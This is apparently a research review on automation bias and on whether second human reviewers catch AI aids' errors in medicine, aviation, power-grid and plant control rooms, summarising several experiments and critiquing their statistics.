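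People in the raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis when they had the AI's help. They were no more accurate overall, and they gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. When people had first answered correctly on their own and then saw wrong advice, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the raised-stakes group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

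Johnson writes that people under raised stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates support a milder claim. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right answer were roughly three times higher for each standard increase in decision time. In the raised-stakes group, the model multiplies that ratio by 0.32, which leaves almost no link between time and keeping the right answer. The estimates therefore don't clearly show that slower decisions were worse in that group. Since people weren't assigned to take more or less time, the pattern could also reflect which pictures each group found difficult.

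One explanation Johnson offers is that people who are unsure of their own judgement and fear the consequences hand the decision to the AI to share the responsibility. This would be a particular problem for second reviewers, who always have somebody else's answer to rely on. Johnson's explanation remains a guess, because the experiment measured answers and times but not people's reasons.

### Ordering people to verify

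Telling people exactly what to do might work better than telling them how much it matters. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment that tested this, as well as whether a second person helps. In the experiment, 144 students worked on a simulated flight as 48 pairs and 48 individuals.

The person flying used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge moved into its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The co-pilot monitored alongside the pilot rather than reviewing finished decisions, and could correct an error only through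 the pilot.

Over four flights, the aid failed to announce six events, giving each crew six chances to make an omission error. It also gave six wrong instructions, such as reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not, and each was a chance to make a commission error. The researchers told everyone that the aid was good but imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked them could catch every error.

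Each crew received one of three sets of instructions. Some crews were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The third group was also told that they must, after a lesson on automation bias that described both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Separately, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid.

| What the crews heard | Average commission errors, out of 6 |
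|---|---|
| You can verify the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must verify the aid's instructions | 3.31 |
| You must verify them, and here is how automation bias works | 2.59 |

Only the lesson significantly reduced errors. Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen clearly helped on its own. Crews in the best group still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions, although they knew about the problem and had a reliable gauge in front of them.

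The lesson's advantage over the ordinary instructions seems well supported, but its advantage over simply ordering crews to verify is less certain than Skitka reports. Each group had about 32 crews whose scores varied widely, and a gap of 0.72 errors between such groups would usually not be statistically significant. No crews received the lesson without the order, so the experiment cannot show what effect the lesson would have alone.

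Nothing reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The word "Verify" appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so it could not draw attention to an event that the aid had missed. Crews were told in the lesson to keep watching when the aid gave no instruction, but that requires constant attention, whereas verifying an instruction is a response to something that has just happened. The events were easy to notice. In another of Skitka's experiments, students working without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with the aid missed 2.44.

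The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. If two people each miss 1.85 of six events (31%) and their misses are unrelated, they should both miss roughly 10% of events, or 0.6 of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment should have detected a drop that large, but it could easily have missed a drop of half an error per crew. The finding therefore rules out the full benefit of an independent second person but not a modest one.

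One reason may be that the co-pilot had the same screen and the same aid. Another may be that the multiplication problems distracted the co-pilot. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from social loafing because it recorded what the crew did, not what each person looked at.

Skitka reports that automation bias was a problem for professional pilots as well as for students. The pilots took part in a companion study that Kathleen Mosier's team ran at NASA's Ames Research Center and published in 2001. The study shows that experience and a colleague together do not eliminate the bias. But every crew had two people, so it cannot show whether the second pilot affected the number of errors.

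### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants pretended to be doctors and classified tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 samples for them and was wrong about 10, all of the same type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

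The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI had labelled wrongly, while the AI's labels were on screen. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its subgroups.

| Experiment and message | With the message | Without the message | Without any AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| 1. The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 29% | not tested |
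| 2. AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | not tested |
| 3. Same message as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, 175 students were told how often the AI was right, how often it was wrong, or neither. Only the students told that it was wrong 20% of the time clearly did better than those told neither, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing how often the AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The results point that way, but the difference between the two messages was not significant.

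The general warning worked well with 198 people in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, which repeated the comparison and added a group without AI. The results differ for no obvious reason, so the warning probably helps a little. Averaging the two results gives a reduction of about 8 percentage points.

People who had read a warning that the AI's labels could be wrong still got 32% of the critical samples wrong when shown its wrong labels. People working without AI got only 4% of these samples wrong, so the correct answer was plainly visible. About 85% of the warned group said they had detected errors by the AI, and on average they estimated its error rate at 20%, close to the true 17%. But knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not tell them which labels were wrong.

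The warning may help more after the AI is gone. At that stage, people who had never used the AI misclassified 6% of the critical samples, compared with 15% for those who had used it with a warning and 24% for those who had used it without one. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from absorbing the AI's mistakes, because only the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the protection is still uncertain. The results from both AI-trained groups suggest that hiding the AI's advice from a reviewer may not be enough if the reviewer has already picked up its mistakes from earlier cases.

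The timing of these warnings may also matter. People read them once, before making 60 decisions. A reviewer who saw a specific warning at the moment of decision, for instance that the aid often misreads a certain type of sensor, would know what to check. None of the three experiments tested this.

### Telling people that they are responsible

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared a warning with a reminder of responsibility. The 93 participants, most of them psychology students, acted as recruiters and used an AI-based dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by clicking through from the opening screen to an applicant's details.

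One group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. A second also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

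People who had read about errors checked more, as measured by time, clicks and pages visited, and they thought more highly of their own decisions. People who had read about their responsibility did not check more than the group with basic instructions. In the whole sample, checking more was correlated with choosing more suitable applicants, but this may be because more conscientious people do both.

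Both texts included an instruction to verify, so the instruction alone cannot explain why only the warning worked. The warning also gave people a reason to expect that checking would find errors, while the legal text explained only why they ought to check. This fits Skitka's result, in which explaining how errors happen worked better than the ordinary instructions, but simply ordering people to verify did not.

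Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight-simulation experiment in which people who were responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, verified more and made better decisions. In Skitka's experiment with students working alone, those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, but this is only a correlation.

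The difference may lie in how real the accountability felt. Students who read a paragraph about data protection law had little to fear from choosing the wrong imaginary applicant. But in Cymek's 2018 experiment, people who expected feedback on their individual performance stopped loafing. If this explanation is right, a signature box that says "I accept responsibility" will probably change little, while a supervisor who knows that someone will review last week's approvals may check more carefully. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

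Accountability could also do harm that these experiments did not measure. A supervisor who expects to answer for a decision might reject correct recommendations to be safe, or approve wrong ones because "the system recommended it" is an easy defence. Which happens probably depends on whether the organisation blames people more for overruling the aid or for following it.

### What an experiment on hurried second reviewers would need

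No experiment described here tested second reviewers who were told to hurry while checking a colleague's decision. The laboratory studies varied the instruction for people working alone, and Skitka's crews worked together but were not told to hurry. The speed-accuracy research makes it reasonable to infer that an "urgent" label makes second reviewers miss more errors, but this has not been established.

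A direct test could use this report's simulated control room. Trained operators would make a series of decisions, and the researchers would plant errors in a small share of them. A second reviewer would then approve or reject each decision, and every reviewer would have exactly two minutes per decision. The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to see a neutral heading, a heading that asked them to decide quickly, or a message that the decision was especially important. The third group would let the researchers separate the effect of urgency from the effect of high stakes.

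Half of the reviewers in each group would hear the operator's answer before judging the meters, and the other half would hear it afterwards. The invented example above implies that hurrying does the most harm to reviewers who have already heard a wrong answer. If hurrying did equal harm in both halves, that would be evidence against this explanation.

The researchers would need to count rejected correct decisions as well as missed errors, since a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything. They would log the readings each reviewer opened and ask for a private judgement before the final decision, to tell whether the reviewer had not looked, had misread the evidence or had deferred. Asking for that judgement might make reviewers more careful, so some should not be asked.

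The experiment would have to be much larger than the Pac-Man study. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% with 80% power takes about 385 planted errors in each condition. With eight errors per reviewer, that means 48 reviewers per condition if every catch is independent. But some people consistently catch more than others, and even a correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's results raises the number to about 80. Comparing the fall in catch rate between primed and independent reviewers would take several times as many reviewers. Planting more errors would be cheaper than recruiting more people, but reviewers who see an error every few minutes soon learn to expect them, whereas a real supervisor may go months without seeing one.

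## What changes when the first operator and the reviewer see the same AI advice?

Keeping the operator quiet until the reviewer has judged, as in that proposed experiment, may not be enough if both can read the AI aid's recommendation on the screen. For example, a faulty sensor might lead the aid to recommend disconnecting a healthy line, and the operator might accept. The reviewer then seems to have two opinions in favour of disconnecting it, although both depend on the same faulty sensor.

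The operator and the reviewer may also see the same selection of data, because an AI aid often selects which readings to display beside its advice. If it leaves out a meter that shows a normal load, nothing prompts either person to check that meter. Hiding the recommendation from the reviewer does not solve this if the reviewer still relies on the readings the aid selected.

### How one error gets past two people

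Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI aid errs in 5% of cases and the operator accepts 60% of those errors. Of 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong, and without a reviewer 30 of those (3% of the total) go through.

| Reviewer | Share of accepted errors the reviewer misses | Errors that go through, per 1,000 cases | Errors the reviewer stops, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 (3%) | 0 |
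| Blinded to the advice and the operator's acceptance | 30% | 9 (0.9%) | 21 |
| Sees both the advice and the acceptance | 80% | 24 (2.4%) | 6 |

The blinded reviewer stops more than three times as many errors for the same salary. But that result depends entirely on the gap between 30% and 80%, so it matters how strongly advice influences a reviewer who has not yet made a judgement.

An operator's acceptance should count for little if the operator accepts most of the AI's wrong recommendations. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and this operator also accepts 95% of its correct recommendations. Acceptance then raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 95% to only 96.8%. An operator who worked independently might accept only 10% of the wrong ones, and acceptance would then raise the chance to 99.4%. A supervisor who mistakes the first operator for the second will expect about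 1 in 180 accepted recommendations to be wrong, when the real figure is about 1 in 31.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a simulation of remote patient monitoring in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods measured how strongly AI advice influenced people's judgments. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each person reviewed 10 historical patient cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. The screen always showed vital signs and lab results. In some conditions it also showed an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

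Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The researchers' article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), gives slightly different ranges of 53% to 67% better and 96% to 120% worse.

These percentages are changes in nurses' concern relative to how well nurses without AI told emergencies from other patients, not error rates, so a loss can exceed 100%. If, to use invented ratings, nurses without AI gave emergencies an average of 7 and other patients an average of 4, the gap would be 3 points. A 60% gain would widen it to 4.8 points. A 100% loss would close it, so nurses would worry equally about both kinds of patient. A 120% loss would reverse it, so they would worry slightly more about the patients who were not emergencies. The published ranges describe the AI at its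 best and worst, so the typical effect was smaller.

According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. When those cases came with misleading predictions, nurses consistently got them wrong. A second nurse would probably have caught many of these errors without seeing the prediction, but repeated them when looking at the same screen. That screen also showed the vital signs, so seeing the right data was not enough to prevent the errors.

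Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. An organisation that hides the AI's conclusion from a reviewer but leaves its highlighting on the screen is therefore still showing part of the advice.

The researchers argue that the AI's advice changed how nurses thought about the patient, which is harder to establish than the change in ratings. They don't think the nurses were lazy or had consciously handed the decision to the AI. The study also included few licensed nurses, and experienced staff might be better at resisting bad predictions, though the analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience.

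Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reports that the team wants organisations to test people and AI together, both when the AI performs well and when it performs badly. If there is a second reviewer, the test should include that person, because a trial with one nurse and one AI cannot show whether a second nurse looking at the same screen would add anything.

### Judging before seeing the advice

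An organisation could let reviewers see the AI's advice only after they have recorded their own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's advice together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answers. The AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged it in red if the score was at least 60%.

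The AI's flag influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI scored just below the threshold for flagging (55% to 59%) and 48% of those it scored just above (60% to 65%), although the AI was almost equally confident about both. Radiologists who judged before seeing the flag reported 25% and 40% of these findings, respectively.

Judging before seeing the AI's advice seemed to help radiologists when the AI was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings that radiologists rarely dispute, where the right answer is most certain. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice at once. When the AI was right, those who judged first did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). With so few radiologists, the four-point gap could easily be chance.

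Overall, judging first did not help. Accuracy was 90% for radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's advice, 91% for those who saw it at once and 94% for the AI alone. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported none would have scored 93%. But both groups also missed about the same share of the findings that were present, at 17% and 16%.

The likely reason is that the radiologists who had already given an answer hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

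That makes the experiment a rough test of the invented chain. If reviewers missed 38% of accepted errors when they saw the advice from the start and 34% when they judged first, they would miss 11.4 and 10.2 errors per 1,000 cases. Blinding would stop about one extra error instead of 15. The comparison is loose, because these radiologists did not see a colleague's acceptance and were not reviewing errors that had already fooled someone. Still, it suggests the benefit of blinding can be small when reviewers are experts who trust their own judgment.

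The radiologists were also less swayed by the AI when more was at stake. For findings that needed immediate care, those who saw the advice from the start reported 67% of what the AI flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their results, so it needs confirmation.

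The experiment also gives some evidence about two people who share advice. Radiologists worked separately, but those who saw the AI advice from the start agreed with each other more than those who made their own judgement first. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.55, compared with 0.49. Part of the higher agreement comes from everyone reading the same flags, but an organisation might take it as a sign of quality. It isn't clear that the shared advice led radiologists to make the same mistakes. When Fogliato and colleagues looked for an effect of inaccurate flags on agreement, they found almost no difference between the groups (0.37 and 0.35).

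Earlier experiments on whether people should make a judgement before seeing advice mostly used participants without special training, and their results were mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which judging first slightly improved predictions, one in which it made no detectable difference, and one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. In puzzle experiments by Swaroop's team, people also copied poor advice less when they answered first. Judging first probably protects people from some of the AI's errors, but it may also lead them to ignore its good advice.

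### Looking less when the AI is confident

A reviewer who sees the advice first can also use it to decide how closely to check. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a link to a Google search and the probability that it was true, as estimated by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

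People spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as equally likely to be true or false. Some of that difference may arise because the statements the AI rated as certainly true were also quicker to check. A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it. Seeing the estimate reduced the average time from 48.3 seconds to 44.6, and the share of statements for which people consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%.

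When the AI reports high confidence, the operator and the supervisor both spend less time on the same cases. This makes sense for one person if the AI is reliable, but when both do it, the AI's confident errors get the weakest check from each of them, though such errors may be rare. A faulty sensor can also make the AI confident and wrong, and this experiment did not test that kind of failure.

When the AI was confident, the fact-checkers overruled it too often and would have been more accurate if they had copied it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. They also estimate that the drop in effort did little damage to the fact-checkers' own judgement. The experiment is good evidence that confident advice makes people check less, but weak evidence that checking less leads to many more errors.

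Blinded reviewers can still make some of the same errors as the AI, because people and the AI find some of the same cases hard. In the study, even people who could not see the AI's estimates did slightly better on the statements it was confident about. An organisation that wants to know how many errors its blinded reviewers would miss should test them on cases that the AI and an operator have already got wrong. A test on ordinary cases would underestimate that number.

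### When several AIs agree

A second AI could check the first, in place of the human reviewer or alongside one. But if the two AIs agree, that might reassure people more than it should. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) studied how 348 people in Japan responded to panels of AI advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered alone, saw the advice of one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of the cases.

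Three AIs helped more than one AI did in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, final accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs brought no further gain.

The table shows what happened with three AIs when a person's first answer was right and most of the panel was wrong.

| Task | Kept the right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept it when two of the three were wrong |
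|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI seems to have made it much easier for people to keep a correct answer. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether the AIs agreed, so the cases that all three AIs got wrong may also have been the ones where people were least sure of themselves. The results for panels of five were weaker. In two tasks, people switched to the majority's answer less often when one AI dissented, but they did not clearly keep more of their correct answers.

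Following a unanimous panel makes sense if its members' errors are unrelated. Three such AIs that are each right 70% of the time will all be right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they are copies of one another, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. A person who sees three matching answers cannot tell which kind of panel produced them. Tsuchiya and Baba used decision trees, simple models that sort cases by a series of questions. The trees all learned from the same examples, so their errors were probably related, even though each tree gave its own answer and reasons.

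### Could a second AI be the checker?

For a second AI's errors to be independent of the first's, the two must not share the things that cause errors, and buying them from different companies does not guarantee this. In the grid example, the second AI would need readings from different sensors, because more computing cannot correct a believable false reading that both AIs rely on. It should also have learned from different data, preferably with a different method, or both may fail in the same unusual conditions. And it should not receive the first AI's answer before giving its own, since that would be another primed check.

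In another invented example, two AIs each give a yes-or-no answer and are each wrong in 5% of cases, and a person investigates only when they disagree.

| Per 1,000 cases | Unrelated errors | Half of the first AI's errors come from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| First AI's errors that the second AI repeats | 2.5 | 26 |
| First AI's errors that a disagreement reveals | 47.5 | 24 |
| Disagreements where the first AI was right | 47.5 | 24 |
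| Cases where the two AIs agree | 90.5% | 95% |

When the two AIs' errors are unrelated, the second AI reveals 95% of the first one's errors, and a person has to investigate only 95 cases instead of 1,000. When their errors share a cause, ten times as many go unnoticed, which is the same loss as between two people at the handbook's "high" level of dependence. Yet the arrangement with the shared cause would look better to a manager, because the AIs agree more often and raise fewer false alarms. An organisation can tell which arrangement it has only by counting how often the second AI repeats the first one's known errors.

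Whoever settles the disagreements also needs a way to tell who is right. When five AIs split three to two in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people became less confident and no more accurate. A supervisor who has two minutes to choose between contradictory recommendations from two AIs needs a meter reading that neither AI has interpreted.

### What a blinded reviewer gives up

Hiding the advice also has drawbacks. An AI may have found a pattern across hundreds of readings, more than a supervisor could work through in two minutes. In the nurse study, people did much better with good predictions than without them. In the second fact-checking experiment, people were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's estimate and 68.9% without it.

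Most of that benefit seems to have come from cases where the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues also tried letting the AI decide those cases alone and giving people only the uncertain ones. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the AI's estimate and 74.7% when they did not, which is no clear difference. Hiding the advice when the AI is unsure may therefore make little difference to accuracy. When the AI is confident, an organisation has to choose between benefiting from its accuracy and keeping an independent check on its rarest errors.

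AI advice can also prompt people to ask for help. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice immediately were more likely than those who judged first to want a colleague's opinion on findings they reported but the AI had not flagged (11% compared with 6%). But they were less likely to want one when they and the AI reported the same finding (1% compared with 3%). If both were wrong about a finding, it would be in this second group, so the radiologist would rarely want a colleague to check it.

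The evidence on speed is mixed. Swaroop's participants solved puzzles faster when the advice came first, and the fact-checkers saved nearly four seconds per statement. The radiologists averaged just over three minutes per image in either order, although those who saw the advice immediately were more likely to feel that it had sped them up.

A blinded reviewer will probably also dispute more correct decisions. Suppose, in the first invented example, that the operator accepts all 950 correct recommendations per 1,000. A blinded reviewer who wrongly objects to 10% of them would raise 95 unnecessary disputes, while a reviewer who sees the advice and wrongly objects to 2% would raise 19. The blinded reviewer therefore stops 15 more errors but raises 76 more unnecessary disputes, or about five for each extra error stopped. In a power grid, disconnecting the wrong line is probably worse than five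 short disputes, as long as someone can settle each one before the two minutes run out.

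## Do these findings hold in the control rooms of critical infrastructure?

The two-minute approval in the grid example is invented, and the best-documented AI aid in a real grid control room gives people much longer. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a second person reviews AI-supported decisions in a working control room, or even in a realistic simulation of one. To judge whether the results from wards, cockpits and screening tasks apply there, we have to rely on how control rooms work and how they differ from the laboratory.

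### How a recommendation reaches a person

| Setting | Who decides | Who could check first | Time available | Best-documented use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, planning for overloads | Control-room operator | Another operator | Up to 24 hours | A planning tool in use |
| Air traffic control | Controller of that piece of airspace | Planning controller, supervisor or pilot | Seconds to about 30 minutes | Prediction and conflict tools; AI agents under test |
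| Nuclear or process plant control room | Control-room operator | Supervisor | Minutes | Simulator experiments |
| Nuclear safety review | Regulator's staff | Managers and independent reviewers | Months | Limited and still emerging |

An overloaded power line can set off a chain of failures that ends in a large blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid operator's control room. Staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE helped write the paper. The tool looks for overloads in the next 24 hours and shows several plans for preventing them, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The human operator chooses what to do and carries it out.

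With hours to spare, a colleague could redo the analysis before anyone acts. The AI offers a list of plans instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject, which is also meant to stop people relying on it too much or too little. Leyli-abadi and colleagues don't report whether this works. Two people choosing from the AI's list can still overlook a better plan that isn't on it, and both may rely on the same wrong forecast. The researchers suggest letting operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. A reviewer could use that feature for an independent check, but the tool didn't have it when they wrote the paper.

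They describe the use of such tools in grid control rooms as "still in its infancy". AI for the engineering studies behind grid operations is at an even earlier stage. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents software that lets an AI agent turn an engineer's request into simulations and summarise the results. The paper calls this a first step and lists reliability, governance and trust among the open problems. A second engineer who read only the agent's summary would be doing a primed check, even if they had several days.

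Air traffic planners also have time, since they may arrange flights and staffing up to seven days ahead. Controllers guiding aircraft in flight lack that time because the aircraft cannot stop while someone reviews a decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses air traffic control as an example of its framework for human oversight. The table applies the framework's four steps to an invented case in which an aid predicts that two aircraft will come too close and recommends turning one left.

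| Step | What the controller does | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the alert with the radar and the flight strips, which record each aircraft's planned route | The controller does not notice a sign that the prediction is wrong, or misreads it |
| Assess risk | Judges how serious the conflict is and how far to trust the aid | The aid has been right all week, so the controller barely considers that it could be wrong |
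| Decide | Accepts, overrides or modifies the advice, asks someone to verify it, switches off the function, or reports the problem | The turn avoids one aircraft but creates a conflict with another |
| Intervene | Gives the pilot an instruction | Too little time is left for a better one |

Verification by another person is only one option at the third step, and the controller has to ask for it. The supervisor mainly watches workload and the performance of the tools across several pieces of airspace, and can switch off a faulty tool. A second check that happens only on request will miss the errors that automation bias produces, because a controller who finds the wrong advice convincing has no reason to ask for one. Similarly, the radiologists who saw AI advice from the start rarely wanted a colleague's opinion on findings that the AI had also reported.

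Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight could fail if the workload is heavy or if the controller and supervisor are unsure who is responsible for what. The researchers also applied the same framework to hiring and found a risk that two overseers would each leave the oversight to the other. These warnings come from analysing examples on paper, not from observing people at work.

Other researchers are testing AI that would do more of the air traffic control itself. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) assesses such agents within a regulated framework. Testing how well an agent handles traffic does not establish whether two people would notice its mistakes.

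### The Turin control-room experiments

The most detailed evidence on AI aids in a simulated control room comes from the Polytechnic University of Turin and Technological University Dublin. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared four formats of support for plant operators.

| Group | Alarms | Instructions for dealing with a fault |
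|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | On paper |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | On screen |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | On screen, with AI suggestions |

The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, each spent about an hour handling three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the easiest scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and the participant had to adjust a valve by hand. The hardest began with a failed temperature controller and led to a flood of alarms. The participant had to call a supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the plant worked on the fault.

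The researchers measured how quickly people reacted and recovered, and recorded what they opened on the screen and where they looked. They also used questionnaires to measure workload and situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that people with unranked alarms took longer to react and opened more screens than they needed. Some followed the wrong procedure because they could not tell which alarm mattered most. Ranking the alarms, which does not require AI, made a big difference.

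*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares people who had on-screen procedures with people who also had the AI. These appear to be groups 3 and 4 of the same experiment, so the papers should not count as separate evidence. The comparison covers 47 people, although the listed group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.

People with the AI reacted and recovered faster, opened fewer screens, followed the operating instructions more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups. The researchers converted the measures to a scale from 0 to 1 before comparing the groups, so the comparison does not show how many seconds the AI saved.

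The AI's effect on situation awareness is unclear. The paper's results section reports lower awareness with the AI, but its abstract reports an increase. People who accepted more of the AI's suggestions scored higher on one of the awareness measures, which may be what the abstract refers to. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked at its suggestions more than at the written procedures. A supervisor who later asked them why they had chosen a valve setting might learn only that the AI had suggested it.

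A more basic limitation is that the experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed a bad suggestion from the AI. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as the best possible, and used the gap between a person's setting and the AI's as one measure of performance. Someone who copied every setting without looking at the plant would have got a perfect score on that measure. The experiment does show that a good aid can make people faster.

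The AI system had a built-in check on the settings it suggested. One model, built from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations, identified the fault and calculated a range of sensible settings. A separate model, trained by trial and error in simulation, suggested an exact setting. The operator saw that setting only if it fell within the range. The two models used different methods, but both relied on readings from the same plant.

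Amazu and colleagues observed that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure, which resembles the earlier experiments in which people relied more on an aid under time pressure. Others stopped using the AI when its advice seemed to conflict with the procedure. When an organisation has just introduced an AI aid, staff may therefore be confused by it or neglect it. Overreliance may come later if the aid proves reliable.

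The hardest scenario also shows that a second person can be right and have no effect. The supervisor advised participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did. Some had not called the supervisor when they should have. Amazu and colleagues think the number of alarms overwhelmed people. The supervisor was giving advice rather than reviewing a decision, and students may follow instructions less closely than employees would. Still, operators in a real emergency would have to consider a reviewer's objection while handling similar alarms.

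One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. A supervisor who had approved the right decision beforehand could not have prevented this mistake, but someone standing beside the operator and checking each action might have.

### Tests with grid operators, controllers and pilots

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's official progress report, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, covers the project's work up to September 2025. By then, the researchers had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, built software that simulates failures and cyberattacks, and written protocols for measuring people's workload, trust and experience of using the AI. The report gives no results from experiments with operators. The project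 is scheduled to run until March 2027.

Workload and trust are worth measuring, but they don't show how many of an AI's errors people catch. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people estimated the AI's error rate quite well and still followed many of its wrong labels. The researchers could use the project's scenarios to test second reviewers by adding wrong recommendations and a second operator who judges them with or without seeing the first operator's answer.

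Abbas and colleagues describe an earlier nuclear plant experiment in which Hsieh's team tested 32 graduate students who had received training and passed qualification tests. An aid that helped the students identify the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a realistic setting. Pilots decided faster when they had recommendations together with support throughout the decision, and their comments suggested that they valued help with gathering information quickly. This gives some support to tools like GridOptions that help people compare options. However, the findings concern speed and ways of thinking, and don't show whether a second pilot would catch a wrong recommendation.

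### When reviewers have months instead of minutes

If time pressure were the main reason reviewers miss errors, slow reviews should be much safer. Stein (2026) considers this in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* for nuclear regulation, where staff may spend months on a technical review and years on a licence. He focuses on AI tools that summarise documents, flag anomalies or make preliminary judgements for the reviewers.

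Stein sees advantages in slow review. Staff have time to reason independently, and they must write down their reasons, which others can challenge. A decision may also pass through preliminary analysis, technical review, management and, for new kinds of problem, independent verification.

But having time does not guarantee independent judgement. Stein describes a medical experiment in which accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. He says the harm was more than three times the benefit, but 11.3 is only about two and a half times 4.4. Clinicians deferred to the AI even without the usual time pressure of clinical work, and explanations of its advice made no significant difference.

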